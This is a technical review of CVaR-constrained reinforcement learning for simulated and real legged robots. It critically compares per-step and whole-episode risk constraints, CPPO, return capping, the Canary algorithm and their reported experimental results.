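
Every step also receives the constant $\lambda(d-\eta)$, here +0.28. This makes no difference if all episodes have the same length, but a hopper's episode ends when it falls, so the constant rewards staying upright. If the cutoff $\eta$ rose above the limit $d$, the constant would become negative and give the hopper an incentive to fall early.

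CPPO penalises every action in a bad episode equally and doesn't apply PPO's clip to the penalty. Here the penalty is part of the reward, so the clip applies to it, and PPO's advantages assign it to the actions that led to the high speed. The policy doesn't need a running total, because the penalty depends only on the current step. By contrast, *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) optimises OCEs of the whole return, which requires history-dependent policies and an enlarged state.

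### The training loop

Lee and colleagues describe their method as a wrapper around a standard algorithm. Each round has three steps:

1. Hold λ and η fixed, and train the policy with unmodified PPO on the adjusted reward. PPO makes ten passes over each batch of 2,048 steps.
2. Run the new policy to collect fresh episodes, and measure the violation and the share of steps above the cutoff.
3. Adjust λ to the violation or slack and move η towards VaR, as CPPO does, but with time steps in place of episodes.

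The wrapper does not change PPO but adds its own settings. Lee and colleagues tried step sizes from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ for λ and η and chose 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both. With steps this small, the starting cutoff matters, so they set it by hand for each robot, from 0 for the swimmer to 1.3 for the half-cheetah.

The theory assumes that PPO finds a nearly optimal policy before each change in λ and η. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method need more computation than one without risk constraints. Their experiments apparently use a single round of PPO between changes.

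### When the Lagrangian problem is exact

The Lagrangian problem may not be equivalent to the constrained one. It minimises, over λ, the highest value that any policy can reach on the adjusted reward. The result is never below the best return that the constraint allows, but it can exceed that return by an amount called the duality gap.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the duality gap is zero when the constraints apply to expected sums of rewards. They assume bounded rewards and Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy to satisfy every constraint by some margin. Their proof describes a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. The return and the constraints are linear in these frequencies, and any mixture of two policies' frequencies is achieved by some policy. The problem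 is therefore convex in the frequencies, though not in a network's parameters θ.

At a fixed cutoff, the per-step CVaR constraint has this form, so the result applies. To include the search for the best cutoff, Lee and colleagues assume that Slater's condition holds for every cutoff in some region around the best one. The user doesn't know this region in advance, but it excludes any cutoff above $d$, because the left side of the constraint then exceeds $d$ under every policy. Whether full duality holds without such an assumption is an open problem.

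Lee and colleagues present this exactness as an advantage over the whole-episode method of Chow and colleagues, but it may not come from constraining risk at each time step. Once the state includes the running total, whole-episode CVaR at a fixed cutoff is also an expected cost, as in SRCPO, so the same argument should apply there too.

For neural policies, the gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ) if we also assume that the network can imitate any policy to within a small error ε in every state. The networks in the experiments don't meet this assumption, because they output a normal distribution over actions. If the best policy goes left or right around an obstacle with equal probability, a normal distribution can only match one option or spread across both, so ε is about 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. At γ = 0.99, the bound then allows a loss of 100 times the largest reward per step, which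 is the most any policy could earn. Paternain and colleagues themselves note that most policies in use don't meet the assumption.

A separate theorem shows that the updates of λ and η approach a stationary point, where small changes bring no improvement, as long as the error from PPO's imperfect solutions stays bounded. The number of updates needed to guarantee a given tolerance can grow with the eighth power of its inverse, so halving the tolerance may take 256 times as many updates.

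### Navigation without violations

The experiments use Safety Gymnasium with a tail fraction of 0.3. Lee and colleagues added random noise to every action, because the simulator is otherwise deterministic, and restarted each episode from the same state. In the navigation tasks, a point robot incurs a cost of 1 at every unsafe step, and the limit is 0. The table gives averages over the last ten evaluation episodes, after 10 million training steps on the goal task and 5 million on the others.

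| Task | PPO: cost | PPO: reward | With wrapper: cost | With wrapper: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing buttons | 150.76 | 24.29 | 0 | 2.58 |
| Circling | 206.74 | 60.18 | 0 | 39.19 |
| Reaching goals | 45.09 | 21.89 | 0 | 13.56 |
| Pushing a box | 38.48 | 0.93 | 0 | 2.42 |

The wrapper eliminated violations on all four tasks, but reward on the button-pressing task fell by almost 90%. On the pushing task, the constrained policy earned more than PPO, so PPO must have stopped well short of the best achievable reward.

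We can learn little about CVaR from these results. Costs are never negative, so the worst 30% of steps can average 0 only if every step costs 0. The constraint is therefore the same at every tail fraction, including α = 1, where it is an ordinary limit on expected cost. No policy can get below a limit of 0, so Slater's condition fails and λ can rise but never fall.

Lee and colleagues compare their method with the results in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, and say theirs is the only PPO-based method with strictly zero violations. But the constrained methods in that paper had a cost limit of 25, so their training did not push the cost down to 0. On the button task, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier had a reward of 5.83, more than twice the wrapper's, and a cost of 32.98. Running this method with a limit of 0 would have made the comparison fair.

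### Speed limits

The walking and swimming robots are a more direct test of CVaR because their speed varies continuously. Each robot's speed limit is half the top speed PPO reached after 10 million steps: 0.74 for the hopper, 0.23 for the swimmer, 2.34 for the walker and 3.21 for the half-cheetah.

Lee and colleagues report these results as curves. After up to 18 million training steps, λ and the cutoff oscillated around stable values. The cutoff matched the VaR, which is the speed that the fastest 30% of steps exceeded in 100 test episodes. Rewards became steadier during training, and the robots moved more cautiously than under ordinary PPO. They compare the method only with unconstrained PPO, so a plain limit on average speed might have worked as well.

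A tail fraction of 0.3 is also lenient, because a policy can meet the CVaR limit and still exceed the speed limit in just under 30% of its steps. That is almost 300 times in a 1,000-step episode, compared with the benchmark's usual cost limit of 25.

### One hundred episodes of one hundred steps

Suppose a hopper runs 100 episodes of 100 steps each, and a step costs 1 if the landing is too hard. Under one policy, a single episode is bad at every step. Under another, every episode is bad at one step. Both have 100 bad steps out of 10,000. Without discounting:

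| | One episode bad at every step | Every episode bad at one step |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost per episode | 1 | 1 |
| Mean cost of the worst 1% of steps | 1 | 1 |
| Mean cost of the worst 1% of episodes | 100 | 1 |
| Episodes with at least one bad step | 1 | 100 |

No per-step constraint can separate these policies at any tail fraction, because their 10,000 step costs are the same apart from the order.

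A per-step limit also bounds whole-episode CVaR, as Bonetti proved for rewards, but the bound is loose. The worst episode contains 1% of all steps, so its average cost per step can't exceed that of the worst 1% of steps. Whole-episode CVaR is therefore at most 100 times per-step CVaR. To guarantee a whole-episode CVaR of at most 10, the per-step limit must be 0.1, which allows only 10 bad steps in 10,000. This limit excludes the policy with one bad step per episode, although that policy's whole-episode CVaR is only 1.

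Constraints on an episode's total cost can't distinguish many small costs from one large one. If the cost is the force of each landing, one policy might land with a force of 1 at every step of a 100-step episode, while another lands only once, with a force of 100. If each policy does the same in every episode, whole-episode CVaR is 100 for both, but the worst 1% of steps averages 1 for the first policy and 100 for the second.

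A per-step constraint therefore suits harm that depends on how extreme a single moment is, such as a speed that could injure a bystander or a torque that could strip a gear. When harm comes from accumulation, as with heat in a motor, a patient's total dose of a drug or losses over a trading period, a whole-episode constraint is the better fit.

Neither per-step nor whole-episode CVaR is suitable for an accident that can happen only once per episode. If one bad landing destroys the robot, the policy with a bad step in every episode destroys 100 robots and the other destroys one. Yet per-step CVaR is the same for both policies, and whole-episode CVaR is lower for the one that destroys 100. For such accidents, the constraint should limit the share of episodes with any bad step.

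## A four-legged robot trained with CVaR-constrained PPO (2025)

A per-step constraint doesn't change PPO's update, but it can't single out bad episodes. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) constrained the return, as in CPPO, and changed the update. They trained controllers for the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, and tested them on hardware. The constrained policies handled several disturbances better than ordinary PPO, but no single tail fraction was best in every case.

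### Returns from short stretches

CPPO waits for whole episodes, applies its CVaR penalty without a clip and sets no upper limit on λ. Zeng and Dixit change all three, and the change to the returns probably matters most. They simulate 2,048 robots in parallel, and each robot walks for only $T$ steps between updates. Waiting for every episode to end would waste much of the simulator's speed, so the value network fills in the rest of the return:

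$$\tilde D=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^T V(s_T)$$

If each robot contributes one stretch per update, about 512 stretches fall in the tail at α = 0.25 and about 102 at α = 0.05. CPPO with a single hopper might collect four episodes in total. The larger samples should remove much of the noise that comes with small tail fractions.

The drawback is that $V(s_T)$ is a mean, and replacing part of a return with its expected value can never lower CVaR and usually raises it. With γ = 0.99, a robot that earns 2 per step has a return of 200. If $T$ is 25, the robot collects 44 of this in the first 25 steps and the value network predicts the other 156. Suppose one robot in ten will trip later and end up with 20 instead of 200, and nothing yet distinguishes it from the others. An accurate value network then gives all ten a return of 182, so the estimated CVaR at α = 0.1 is 182, although the true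 CVaR is 20.

The trip does lower $\tilde D$ in the later stretch where it happens. But if one 1,000-step episode in ten contains a trip, only about one stretch in 400 contains one. The constraint therefore applies to the worst stretches rather than the worst episodes, and falls make up a smaller part of the tail than they would if it were measured over whole episodes.

### A floor that stays out of reach

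Like CPPO's floor, the floor β moves with the policy. After each update, it becomes a moving average of VaR:

$$\beta\leftarrow 0.7\,\beta+0.3\,\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(\tilde D)$$

For the ten returns at α = 0.2, VaR is 20 under Zeng and Dixit's definition, and CVaR is −10. If β starts at 0 and the policy stays the same, the floor rises to 6, 10.2 and 13.1 over the first three updates and reaches 19.4 after ten. The violation levels off at 30.

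Zeng and Dixit chose this rule to keep the constraint active. CVaR is never above VaR, so a policy that has stopped improving violates the constraint unless all its tail returns are equal. If a policy improves quickly, its CVaR can exceed the floor because the average lags by a few updates. In the example, the tail returns would have to rise by more than about 9 per update for this to happen.

Under a permanent violation, λ would grow forever, which makes the cap on λ essential. Once λ reaches its maximum, the algorithm maximises

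$$J(\pi)+\lambda_{\max}\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\tilde D)$$

This is a fixed mixture of the mean and CVaR. The user controls the mixture through $\lambda_{\max}$ and α but can't require a particular tail return. Zeng and Dixit also cite the argument by Ying and colleagues that satisfying a CVaR constraint makes a policy robust. That argument has a gap, and it can't help much here anyway because the floor is designed so that the policy rarely satisfies the constraint.

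### Which way the penalty clips

Let $S=(\eta-\tilde D)^+$ be the shortfall of a stretch and $w$ the probability ratio of an action in it. The printed loss contains the penalty

$$\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\min\big(wS,\ (1+\delta)S\big)$$

where δ is a clipping threshold. Training minimises this penalty, so it should make the actions in bad stretches less likely, up to a limit. Since $S$ is never negative, the printed formula puts the limit on the wrong side. PPO's treatment of a bad action corresponds to $\max(wS,(1-\delta)S)$. With δ = 0.2, the two compare as follows:

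| Ratio w | Printed penalty | PPO's treatment of a bad action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (action already much less likely) | keeps pushing down | stops |
| 1 | pushes down | pushes down |
| 1.5 (action has become more likely) | stops | keeps pushing down |

Schulman and colleagues used a minimum in PPO because it gives a pessimistic lower bound on an objective that training *maximises*. The pessimistic choice for a quantity that training minimises, such as a cost, is the maximum. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) uses a maximum for the cost term of P3O, the fixed-penalty method that did well against C-TRPO. The minimum in the quadruped paper may be a misprint, and the code may use a maximum.

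Even as printed, the penalty is gentler than CPPO's because it uses the ratio $w$, which shrinks as the action becomes rarer. In the earlier torque example, this penalty's push would weaken but never stop completely as the mean torque moved away, whereas CPPO's push grew.

Clipping can do harm where it does remove the printed penalty's gradient. Suppose an action in a bad stretch has a positive advantage, both clipping thresholds are 0.2, and updates from other samples have raised the action's ratio to 1.5. Neither PPO's objective nor the penalty gives a gradient there, so nothing in this sample pulls the ratio back. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried a version of PPO whose clip also removed the gradient after a move in the wrong direction, and it performed extremely badly. In the quadruped loss, only the penalty has this fault.

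Correcting the formula would not strictly limit the probability ratio either. Wang and colleagues found ratios above 4 on almost all their tasks with ordinary PPO, even though the upper clipping bound was 1.2.

Clipping in either form can't prevent extreme tail returns from producing unbounded gradients when α is small, although Zeng and Dixit also say that it does. No clip applies at the start of an update, when the gradient is proportional to $\lambda S/\alpha$. The cap on λ helps, but the weight on each unit of shortfall still grows as α shrinks.

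### Training, and two methods that maximise CVaR

The simulated robots learned to follow velocity commands on flat ground. The reward rose as a robot matched the command more closely and fell for tilting, bouncing, high torques and jerky actions. Zeng and Dixit varied the strength and damping of the joints, added sensor noise and gradually increased the commanded speeds. Training ran for 30,000 steps per robot, about 61 million in total, and took 15 minutes on a workstation with one graphics card.

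They trained each method ten times, with α = 0.25 for the risk-averse ones. Their method started more slowly than PPO, which they attribute to the penalty, and ended at about the same mean return. The original CPPO was unstable and slower to converge. Their CPPO baseline lacked both the clip and the completed returns, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. The completed returns seem more likely to have helped, because the clip as printed does so little.

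The other two baselines maximise CVaR directly. The standard way to do this keeps only the worst fraction α of episodes, which here means discarding three in four. Learning is slow because little data remains and the policy can't learn from its best episodes.

*Return Capping* keeps every episode but counts any return above a cap $C$ as $C$. The method maximises $\mathbb{E}[\min(D,C)]$, and the paper proves that this yields the policy with the best CVaR if $C$ equals that policy's VaR. Under any policy, the worst fraction α of episodes contributes at most α times the policy's CVaR to the capped mean, and the rest contribute at most $(1-\alpha)C$. The policy with the best CVaR maximises both contributions when $C$ equals its VaR, so no other policy has a higher capped mean. This VaR isn't known in advance, so the cap follows a moving average of the current VaR, much like Zeng and Dixit's floor.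 A lower limit on the cap helps keep the gradient from vanishing early in training.

In a version of the guarded maze, return capping found the safe path in all six runs. PPO trained on only the worst episodes found it in two of six runs, and the standard CVaR policy gradient found it in none.

Capping still hides differences between good episodes. With a cap of 20, the ten returns become nine 20s and one −40, so a return of 100 counts no more than a return of 20. A constrained method keeps this information. Because $\min(D,\eta)=\eta-(\eta-D)^+$, the penalised return in the Lagrangian equals

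$$D+\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\min(D,\eta)$$

apart from a constant. This is the ordinary return plus a weighted copy of the capped return. Return capping corresponds to the limit in which the weight λ/α is so large that the ordinary return no longer matters.

Distributional PPO comes from Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. Its value network predicts quantiles of the future return. For a CVaR objective, the mean of the lowest quantiles replaces the ordinary value in PPO's advantages:

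$$r_t+\gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(s_{t+1})-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(s_t)$$

where $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(s)$ is the CVaR of the future return from state $s$. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (2023) uses the same formula. An action that improves only the good outcomes from a state gets no credit for it.

Schneider and colleagues found that CVaR did worst of the variants they tried, perhaps because it ignores part of the distribution. They preferred a risk measure that gives every quantile some weight. They trained each variant only once, so this is weak evidence. In a separate test with ten runs, distributional PPO without risk aversion scored 27.6 and PPO scored 27.9, so the quantile network alone doesn't seem to slow learning.

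In Zeng and Dixit's test, the two CVaR-maximising methods behaved similarly for much of training and learned less from successful episodes. However, the plot shows mean return, which these methods do not try to maximise. A plot of CVaR would have been a fairer comparison and would also have shown whether the constraint improved the worst returns during training.

CVaR can also guide training without changing PPO's objective. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues, 2026) uses the CVaR of predicted safety costs to choose which conditions a robot practises in. On a real four-legged robot, this reduced the incidence of lower-leg collisions by 63% compared with choosing conditions by learning progress.

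### Eight altered simulations

For the robustness tests, Zeng and Dixit trained constrained policies at five tail fractions, from 0.05 to 0.75, and compared them with ordinary PPO. They used ten training runs per setting and tested each policy on 1,000 simulated robots.

| Change to the simulation | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Drifting noise in the velocity readings | small α |
| Joint commands arrive 0.05 s late | small α |
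| Rough ground, height differences up to 10 cm | small α |
| Random change of velocity every 5 s | small α |
| Random friction between 0.3 and 0.7 | α = 0.25 |
| Old sensor readings replace current ones 60% of the time | α = 0.25 |
| Random joint gain between 10 and 50 | PPO |
| Slope of 20 degrees | PPO |

The policy trained at α = 0.05 had nearly twice PPO's mean return and CVaR in only two of the eight unseen environments, one with drifting noise and one with late commands. The paper's abstract, however, gives this factor for unseen environments in general.

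In the first four simulations, performance improved as α got smaller. Chance is unlikely to produce that pattern four times, although testing five constrained policies against one PPO baseline does give a constrained policy more chances to score best. The robots restarted from a random state every 100 steps, about two seconds at the real robot's control rate, so the scores measure recovery from a disturbance more than the ability to walk for a long time without falling.

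Zeng and Dixit say PPO won in two conditions because those were closest to training. This is hard to accept for a 20-degree slope, since training took place on flat ground, or for the joint gain, which varied only between 22 and 27 in training. A slope may require more forceful steps than a cautious policy takes, and the real robot's behaviour on a ramp supports this.

### Flat ground, a ramp and hidden cones

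The hardware tests compared PPO with the policies for α = 0.05 and α = 0.25. The robot walked back and forth on flat ground, crossed a ramp at 0.7 m/s, and walked on artificial turf with soft 11 cm soccer cones hidden underneath. A trial on the turf, which the paper calls grass, succeeded if the robot stayed on its feet and followed commands for 80 seconds. The times given for grass show how long the robot lasted.

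| Terrain | Policy | Success | Reward per second | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | α = 0.05 | 100% | 1.05 ± 0.20 | 18.0 ± 5.0 |
| Flat | α = 0.25 | 100% | 1.31 ± 0.25 | 15.0 ± 7.0 |
| Flat | PPO | 100% | 1.35 ± 0.30 | 12.0 ± 6.0 |
| Ramp | α = 0.05 | 55% | 0.95 ± 0.35 | 19.0 ± 8.0 |
| Ramp | α = 0.25 | 70% | 1.32 ± 0.32 | 12.5 ± 6.4 |
| Ramp | PPO | 30% | 1.18 ± 0.46 | 7.4 ± 6.3 |
| Grass | α = 0.05 | 85% | 1.01 ± 0.13 | 77.0 ± 9.4 |
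| Grass | α = 0.25 | 60% | 1.14 ± 0.32 | 59.2 ± 28.1 |
| Grass | PPO | 55% | 1.09 ± 0.44 | 64.2 ± 36.0 |

Caution did not help on flat ground, where every policy succeeded and the most cautious one was slowest. On the ramp, the policy with α = 0.25 had the highest success rate and reward. On grass, the policy with α = 0.05 stayed upright most often but had the lowest reward.

The policies failed in different ways. On the ramp, the α = 0.05 policy was unable to climb in 30% of trials, while the α = 0.25 policy mostly failed by drifting off the side. With the PPO policy, the robot lost its balance after unexpected contacts. A robot that stalls at the foot of a ramp has failed the task but is probably undamaged, so the success rates understate how much safer the cautious α = 0.05 policy was.

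Several of the reported numbers are inconsistent. Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials per policy and terrain, but 55%, 70%, 30% and 85% are not possible with 15 trials. All the percentages would be possible with 20. PPO has the highest reward rate on grass in the text, but α = 0.25 has the highest in the table. PPO's spread of 36 seconds on grass is also too large for times between 0 and 80 seconds with a mean of 64.2, so either some trials ran longer or the reported spread is wrong.

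If there were 20 trials, the robot succeeded on the ramp 14 times with α = 0.25 and 6 times with PPO, which gives a p-value of about 0.03 in Fisher's exact test. On grass, it succeeded 17 times with α = 0.05 and 11 times with PPO, which gives a p-value of about 0.08. These are the largest gaps out of several comparisons, so even the ramp result is only suggestive. The trials also appear to use one trained network per setting, and another training run might produce a different gait. The simulations make the hardware results more convincing, because ten training runs per setting led to a similar trade-off.

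### Choosing α during deployment

Since the best α depends on the terrain, Zeng and Dixit let the robot choose among the trained policies as it walks. They treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and observes only the reward of the option it picked. Each policy's score is its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is larger if the policy's rewards vary a lot, and it shrinks as the policy gets more trials. The robot runs the policy with the highest score for a short episode and then updates the scores.

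In seven trials per terrain, the rule settled on PPO for flat ground and α = 0.25 for the ramp within 5,000 time steps (about two minutes). On grass, it ended up splitting its choices between α = 0.25 (53%) and PPO (47%). It ruled out α = 0.05, the policy with the highest success rate there.

Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that the bandit ranks policies by the training reward, so it does not favour a safer policy that earns less. The reward has no explicit penalty for falling, and a fast policy can earn a lot before it falls. The bandit also spends time on weaker policies while trying them out. After 1,250 steps on the ramp, it was still choosing PPO 54% of the time, although PPO had the lowest success rate there.

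The rule also assumes that each policy's average reward stays constant. This assumption fails when the robot walks from grass onto a ramp. Zeng and Dixit suggest using only recent episodes, which requires more tuning. Computing the reward requires the robot's velocity, which a motion-capture system supplied in these tests. Outside the laboratory, the robot would have to estimate its velocity, and errors in that estimate would affect the ranking.

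Schneider and colleagues let an operator or a navigation system choose the level of risk aversion. Their single policy takes that level as an input, so it can be changed at any moment without trial runs. When they commanded a real robot to climb a 41 cm step, it refused in about 86% of trials at the most cautious setting. At the neutral and risk-seeking settings, it tried every time and always failed.

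A bandit could instead rank policies by the CVaR of their rewards. But estimating CVaR takes many more trials than estimating a mean, and on a real robot the bad trials it depends on are often falls. Zeng and Dixit leave the use of risk measures at deployment to future work.

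## PPO, CPPO and trust-region methods under one fixed safety limit (2026)

Most experiments so far used different limits, and several never measured the worst episodes. Tangri and Calliess trained five algorithms under one fixed requirement, which allowed at most 2% of episodes to have a cost above a limit $d$. On their walking robot, ordinary PPO earned by far the most reward but exceeded the limit in most episodes. CPPO earned only a small fraction of that reward and still failed to meet the requirement. The safest algorithm was their own, Canary, which does not directly estimate the tail of the cost distribution.

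### One requirement, five algorithms

The three tasks differ in kind. Tangri and Calliess trained each algorithm 30 times per task, with different random seeds.

| Task | Kind | What the policy does | Cost limit d | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | continuous control | makes a four-legged robot run on a limited battery | 150 | 10 million |
| PointGoal | continuous control | steers a point robot to goals | 100 | 2 million |
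| IcyLake | grid with discrete moves | crosses a frozen lake | 5.5 | 1 million |

PPO does not enforce the safety requirement, and each of the other algorithms applies it in a form it supports. CPO uses an indicator cost, which is 1 for an episode above the limit and 0 otherwise, and constrains its expected value to at most 0.02. CPPO and CVaR-CPO constrain the mean cost of the worst 2% of episodes to at most $d$. Canary limits a combination of the cost's mean and standard deviation.

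CPPO and CVaR-CPO therefore aim to meet a stricter limit than the shared probability limit. Any policy that meets a CVaR limit also meets the matching probability limit, so a run that misses the probability limit has also missed its own CVaR limit.

### Why tail estimates get noisier as the tail shrinks

The plain estimate of the CVaR gradient uses only the episodes beyond the cutoff, which make up 2% of episodes at α = 0.02.

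Tangri and Calliess measure the noise by the relative variance, which is the variance of the estimate divided by the square of the true value. For a gradient estimated from $N$ independent episodes, it equals

$$\frac1N\Big(\frac{R}{q}-1\Big)\ \ge\ \frac{1-q}{qN}$$

where $q$ is the probability that an episode contributes. $R$ measures how much the contributions differ from each other. It is 1 if they are all the same and larger otherwise. For CVaR, $q=\alpha$, so the relative variance scales as $1/(\alpha N)$ as long as $R$ stays bounded. With 50 episodes:

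| Tail fraction α | Expected tail episodes | Lowest possible noise, as a share of the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 42% |
| 0.02 | 1 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 141% |

The last column is the square root of the bound. At α = 0.02, the noise is about as large as the gradient even in the best case, and in practice $R$ is above 1. The bound applies to the plain estimate from a single batch. A learned critic, like the one in CVaR-CPO, also uses earlier batches and can do better than the bound.

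CPO's indicator has a worse problem, because only episodes above the limit contribute to the gradient estimate. A safer policy produces fewer of them, which leaves CPO less data for learning to stay safe. If a policy exceeds the limit in 0.2% of episodes, a batch of 50 contains 0.1 such episodes on average, and the noise in the estimate is at least 3.2 times the gradient.

Estimating CVaR can be much easier than estimating its gradient. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the worst 2% all lie between 0.98 and 1, so the cutoff alone gives CVaR to within 0.02. But those few episodes provide little information about which actions would lower it. An algorithm can therefore detect reliably that it is violating the limit and still lack the information to correct its policy.

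After training, estimating a fixed policy's CVaR accurately can still take many costly runs, as Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) note in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*. They concentrate test samples on the parts of a process whose randomness affects the tail most. This requires sampling those parts separately, which is possible in some simulated workflows but hardly possible with a robot walking across a field.

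Canary estimates only the mean of $C$ and the mean of $C^2$. Every episode with any cost contributes to both, and on EcoAnt every moving robot uses energy, so $q$ is close to 1. The noise then does not depend on the tail fraction. Tangri and Calliess point out that this advantage disappears if at most a fraction α of episodes have any cost.

Very uneven costs can remove the advantage too. Suppose 99 episodes in 100 cost 10 and one costs 1,000. The rare episode then supplies 99% of the mean square, and the relative variance of that estimate is about $97/N$. The bound for the CVaR gradient at α = 0.01 is nearly the same, at $99/N$. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that the contributions stay comparable in size as the tail fraction shrinks. But a rare catastrophe among many low-cost episodes is the situation in which people want a tail constraint.

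### Canary: seven standard deviations below the limit

Canary relies on Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's. If a random cost has mean $m$ and standard deviation σ, then for any gap $g>0$,

$$\mathbb{P}(C\ge m+g)\ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+g^2}$$

whatever the shape of the distribution. Taking $g=d-m$ and requiring the right side to be at most α gives

$$m+\sigma\sqrt{\frac1\alpha-1}\ \le\ d$$

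At α = 0.02 the square root is exactly 7, so the mean cost must stay seven standard deviations below the limit. The Gaussian CVaR formula used by TRC and WCSAC has the same form with a much smaller factor:

| Tail fraction α | Factor in Canary's condition | Factor in Gaussian CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.40 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 0.02 | 7 | 2.42 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 2.67 |

If the standard deviation is 10 and the limit is 150, Canary's condition requires a mean cost of at most 80, while a Gaussian CVaR limit would allow a mean of up to 125.8.

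No factor below 7 would be safe for every distribution. If 98% of episodes have a cost of 78.6 and the other 2% have a cost of 150, the mean is 80 and the standard deviation is 10, so the limit of 150 is exactly seven standard deviations above the mean. This distribution also has the highest CVaR possible for its mean and standard deviation, because any variation within the tail, or within the rest, would account for some of the variance without raising the tail's mean. Canary's condition therefore guarantees that the CVaR limit is met as well as the probability limit.

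The algorithm uses the squared form, $(1/\alpha-1)\sigma^2\le(d-m)^2$, together with the condition $m\le d$, because squaring discards the sign of $d-m$. With a limit of 150, a policy with a mean cost of 220 and a standard deviation of 10 would satisfy the squared condition.

To predict how an update changes σ, Canary writes the square of the episode cost as a sum over time steps. A step with cost $c_t$ contributes $c_t^2+2y_tc_t$, where $y_t$ is the cost accumulated before it. For example, three steps with costs of 1, 2 and 3 contribute 1, 8 and 27, which add up to 36, the square of 6. Because each contribution depends on the running total, the state has to include it, as in the 2014 methods. Canary can then treat the mean square like any other expected cost, with its own critic and advantages. The squared mean can't be written as such a sum, so Canary predicts the new mean and squares the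 prediction.

The update is a CPO step with two constraints, and it depends on what the trust region allows:

1. If some policy in the region meets both conditions, Canary picks the one with the highest predicted return.
2. If only the condition on the mean is within reach, it keeps to that condition and gets as close as it can to the other, ignoring reward.
3. If even the mean is out of reach, it lowers the mean cost as far as the region allows.

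Tangri and Calliess extend CPO's worst-case bound to this update. The bound has $(1-\gamma_c)^2$ in the denominator, where $\gamma_c$ is the cost discount factor. They set $\gamma_c$ to 1 in their experiments, which makes the bound infinite, so the evidence for Canary is empirical.

### What safety cost on EcoAnt

| Method | What it limits | Reward | Episodes above the limit (2% allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|
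| PPO | nothing | 1,321 | 69% |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR, in a trust-region step | 123 | 3.8% |
| Canary | mean and standard deviation, in a trust-region step | 81 | 0.2% |
| CPPO | CVaR, with a multiplier | 48 | 4.8% |

Every constrained method in the table earned less than 10% of PPO's reward. The robot trained with PPO runs fast and drains its battery in two out of three episodes, and running anywhere near that speed seems to exceed the energy limit.

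CPPO earned less reward than either trust-region method and violated the safety limit more often. Its reward was 39% of CVaR-CPO's, and its violation rate was slightly higher. The choice between the two trust-region methods is less clear, because Canary earned a third less reward than CVaR-CPO but exceeded the limit about one-nineteenth as often, and only Canary's average met the requirement.

Canary's rate is also a tenth of what the requirement allows. Someone who can tolerate 2% would probably prefer a policy between the two, one that is faster than Canary and uses more of the allowance. With the factor of 7, the only way to ask for such a policy is to state a looser requirement than the real one.

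On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every Canary run fell short of the seven standard deviations that its Cantelli bound required, yet most stayed under 2%. Cantelli's inequality therefore guaranteed nothing about these policies. They stayed safe because the robots produced distributions milder than the worst one the inequality allows.

The paper's January version, *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, tested an earlier form of Canary on EcoAnt with 10% of failures allowed and five seeds. With a battery of 500 units, where even an untrained robot is safe, Canary never drained the battery during training, while CPO and CPPO sometimes did. Tangri and Calliess explain that Canary can learn from ordinary variation in energy use, but CPO and CPPO have to reach the limit to locate it. With a battery of 50 units, where training starts in violation, CPO and CPPO struggled to earn reward within the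 limit.

### Ice and snow

IcyLake separates average cost from tail cost. In the January version, each tile of deep snow had a cost of 2. Each ice tile had a cost of 0.5, plus another 10 if the traveller slipped, which happened one time in ten, so its average cost was 1.5. A six-tile snow path always had a total cost of 12. A six-tile ice path averaged 9, but its total was at least 23 in the 11% of crossings with two or more slips. With a limit of 15, only the snow path was safe.

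PPO took the ice, as did CPO with a limit on expected cost. CPPO, which had to keep the worst 5% of costs below 15, met that limit on average but still violated it in some cases. The early version of Canary switched entirely to snow.

The later test allowed 2% of episodes to exceed a limit of 5.5. Tangri and Calliess tried 12 settings for CPPO, and all of them ended with violations in 32% to 37% of episodes and a reward of about 1, the full reward for reaching the goal. Raising the multiplier to its maximum made no difference. CPPO exceeded the limit more often than PPO, which had no constraint.

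The paper concludes that the CVaR penalty gives no usable gradient at this tail fraction. A likely reason is that only the worst 2% of crossings are penalised, and on ice those are the unluckiest ones. The policy made much the same moves in them as in the many violations that went unpenalised, so comparing the two groups gives little evidence that snow would be safer.

### How fair was the comparison?

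Tangri and Calliess tuned only CPPO, because its multiplier has no established defaults for such tasks, and this gave CPPO an advantage. On EcoAnt, they varied the gain, which controls how strongly the multiplier reacts to the current violation, over a fortyfold range. Violations fell as the gain rose to 600, but were still about twice the allowed rate at that point. Larger gains destabilised the multiplier and made the reward collapse.

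The search affected how the rewards compare, because it ranked settings by how well they kept to the limit and used reward only to break ties. CPPO's reward of 48 therefore comes from the workable setting that kept to the limit best, and another setting might have produced a higher reward with more violations. CVaR-CPO ran without a search, using CPO's default trust region, so tuning might lower its 3.8%.

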